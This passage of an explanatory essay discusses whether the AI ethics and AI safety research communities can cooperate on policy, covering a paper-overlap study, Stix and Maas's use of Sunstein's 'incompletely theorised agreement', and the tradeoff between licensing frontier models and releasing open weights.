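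This is good evidence that the subjects overlap, but it doesn't show that working on them together leads to better laws. One researcher classified every paper from its title and abstract, which aren't enough to tell whether two authors would agree on a policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out funding, lobbying and the communities' deeper philosophical differences, and they admit that some of these may be the main causes of the worst conflicts. They also admit that compromise could weaken regulation or help companies look responsible without changing what they do.

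Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made a more political proposal in 2021. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who noticed that people often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One person may want to protect an endangered species because God made it, and another because it might contain a useful drug, but both can vote for the same law. Stix and Maas thought researchers concerned with near-term problems and those concerned with long-term ones could cooperate on AI policy in the same way.

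The fight over state laws shows how this can work. Everyone involved wanted states to keep the power to regulate AI, so nobody had to say whether AGI was coming. It helped that they only had to stop something. A group writing a new law has to agree on definitions, budgets and penalties, so its members' reasons start to matter again. An agreement can also break down when circumstances change. If auditors found no dangerous abilities in models for five years in a row, sceptics might want to move the money to welfare software, while AI safety researchers might say the audits were needed more than ever.

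The two sides sometimes want incompatible policies. If a government allows only a few licensed companies to train the most powerful models, inspectors can monitor those models more easily, which many AI safety researchers would welcome. But the licences would also give those companies even more power, which many AI ethics researchers fear most. If the government instead lets anyone download and modify such models, more people can study them and compete with the large companies, but nobody can recall a dangerous one. Legislators choosing between these policies have to consider how capable the models are likely to become.
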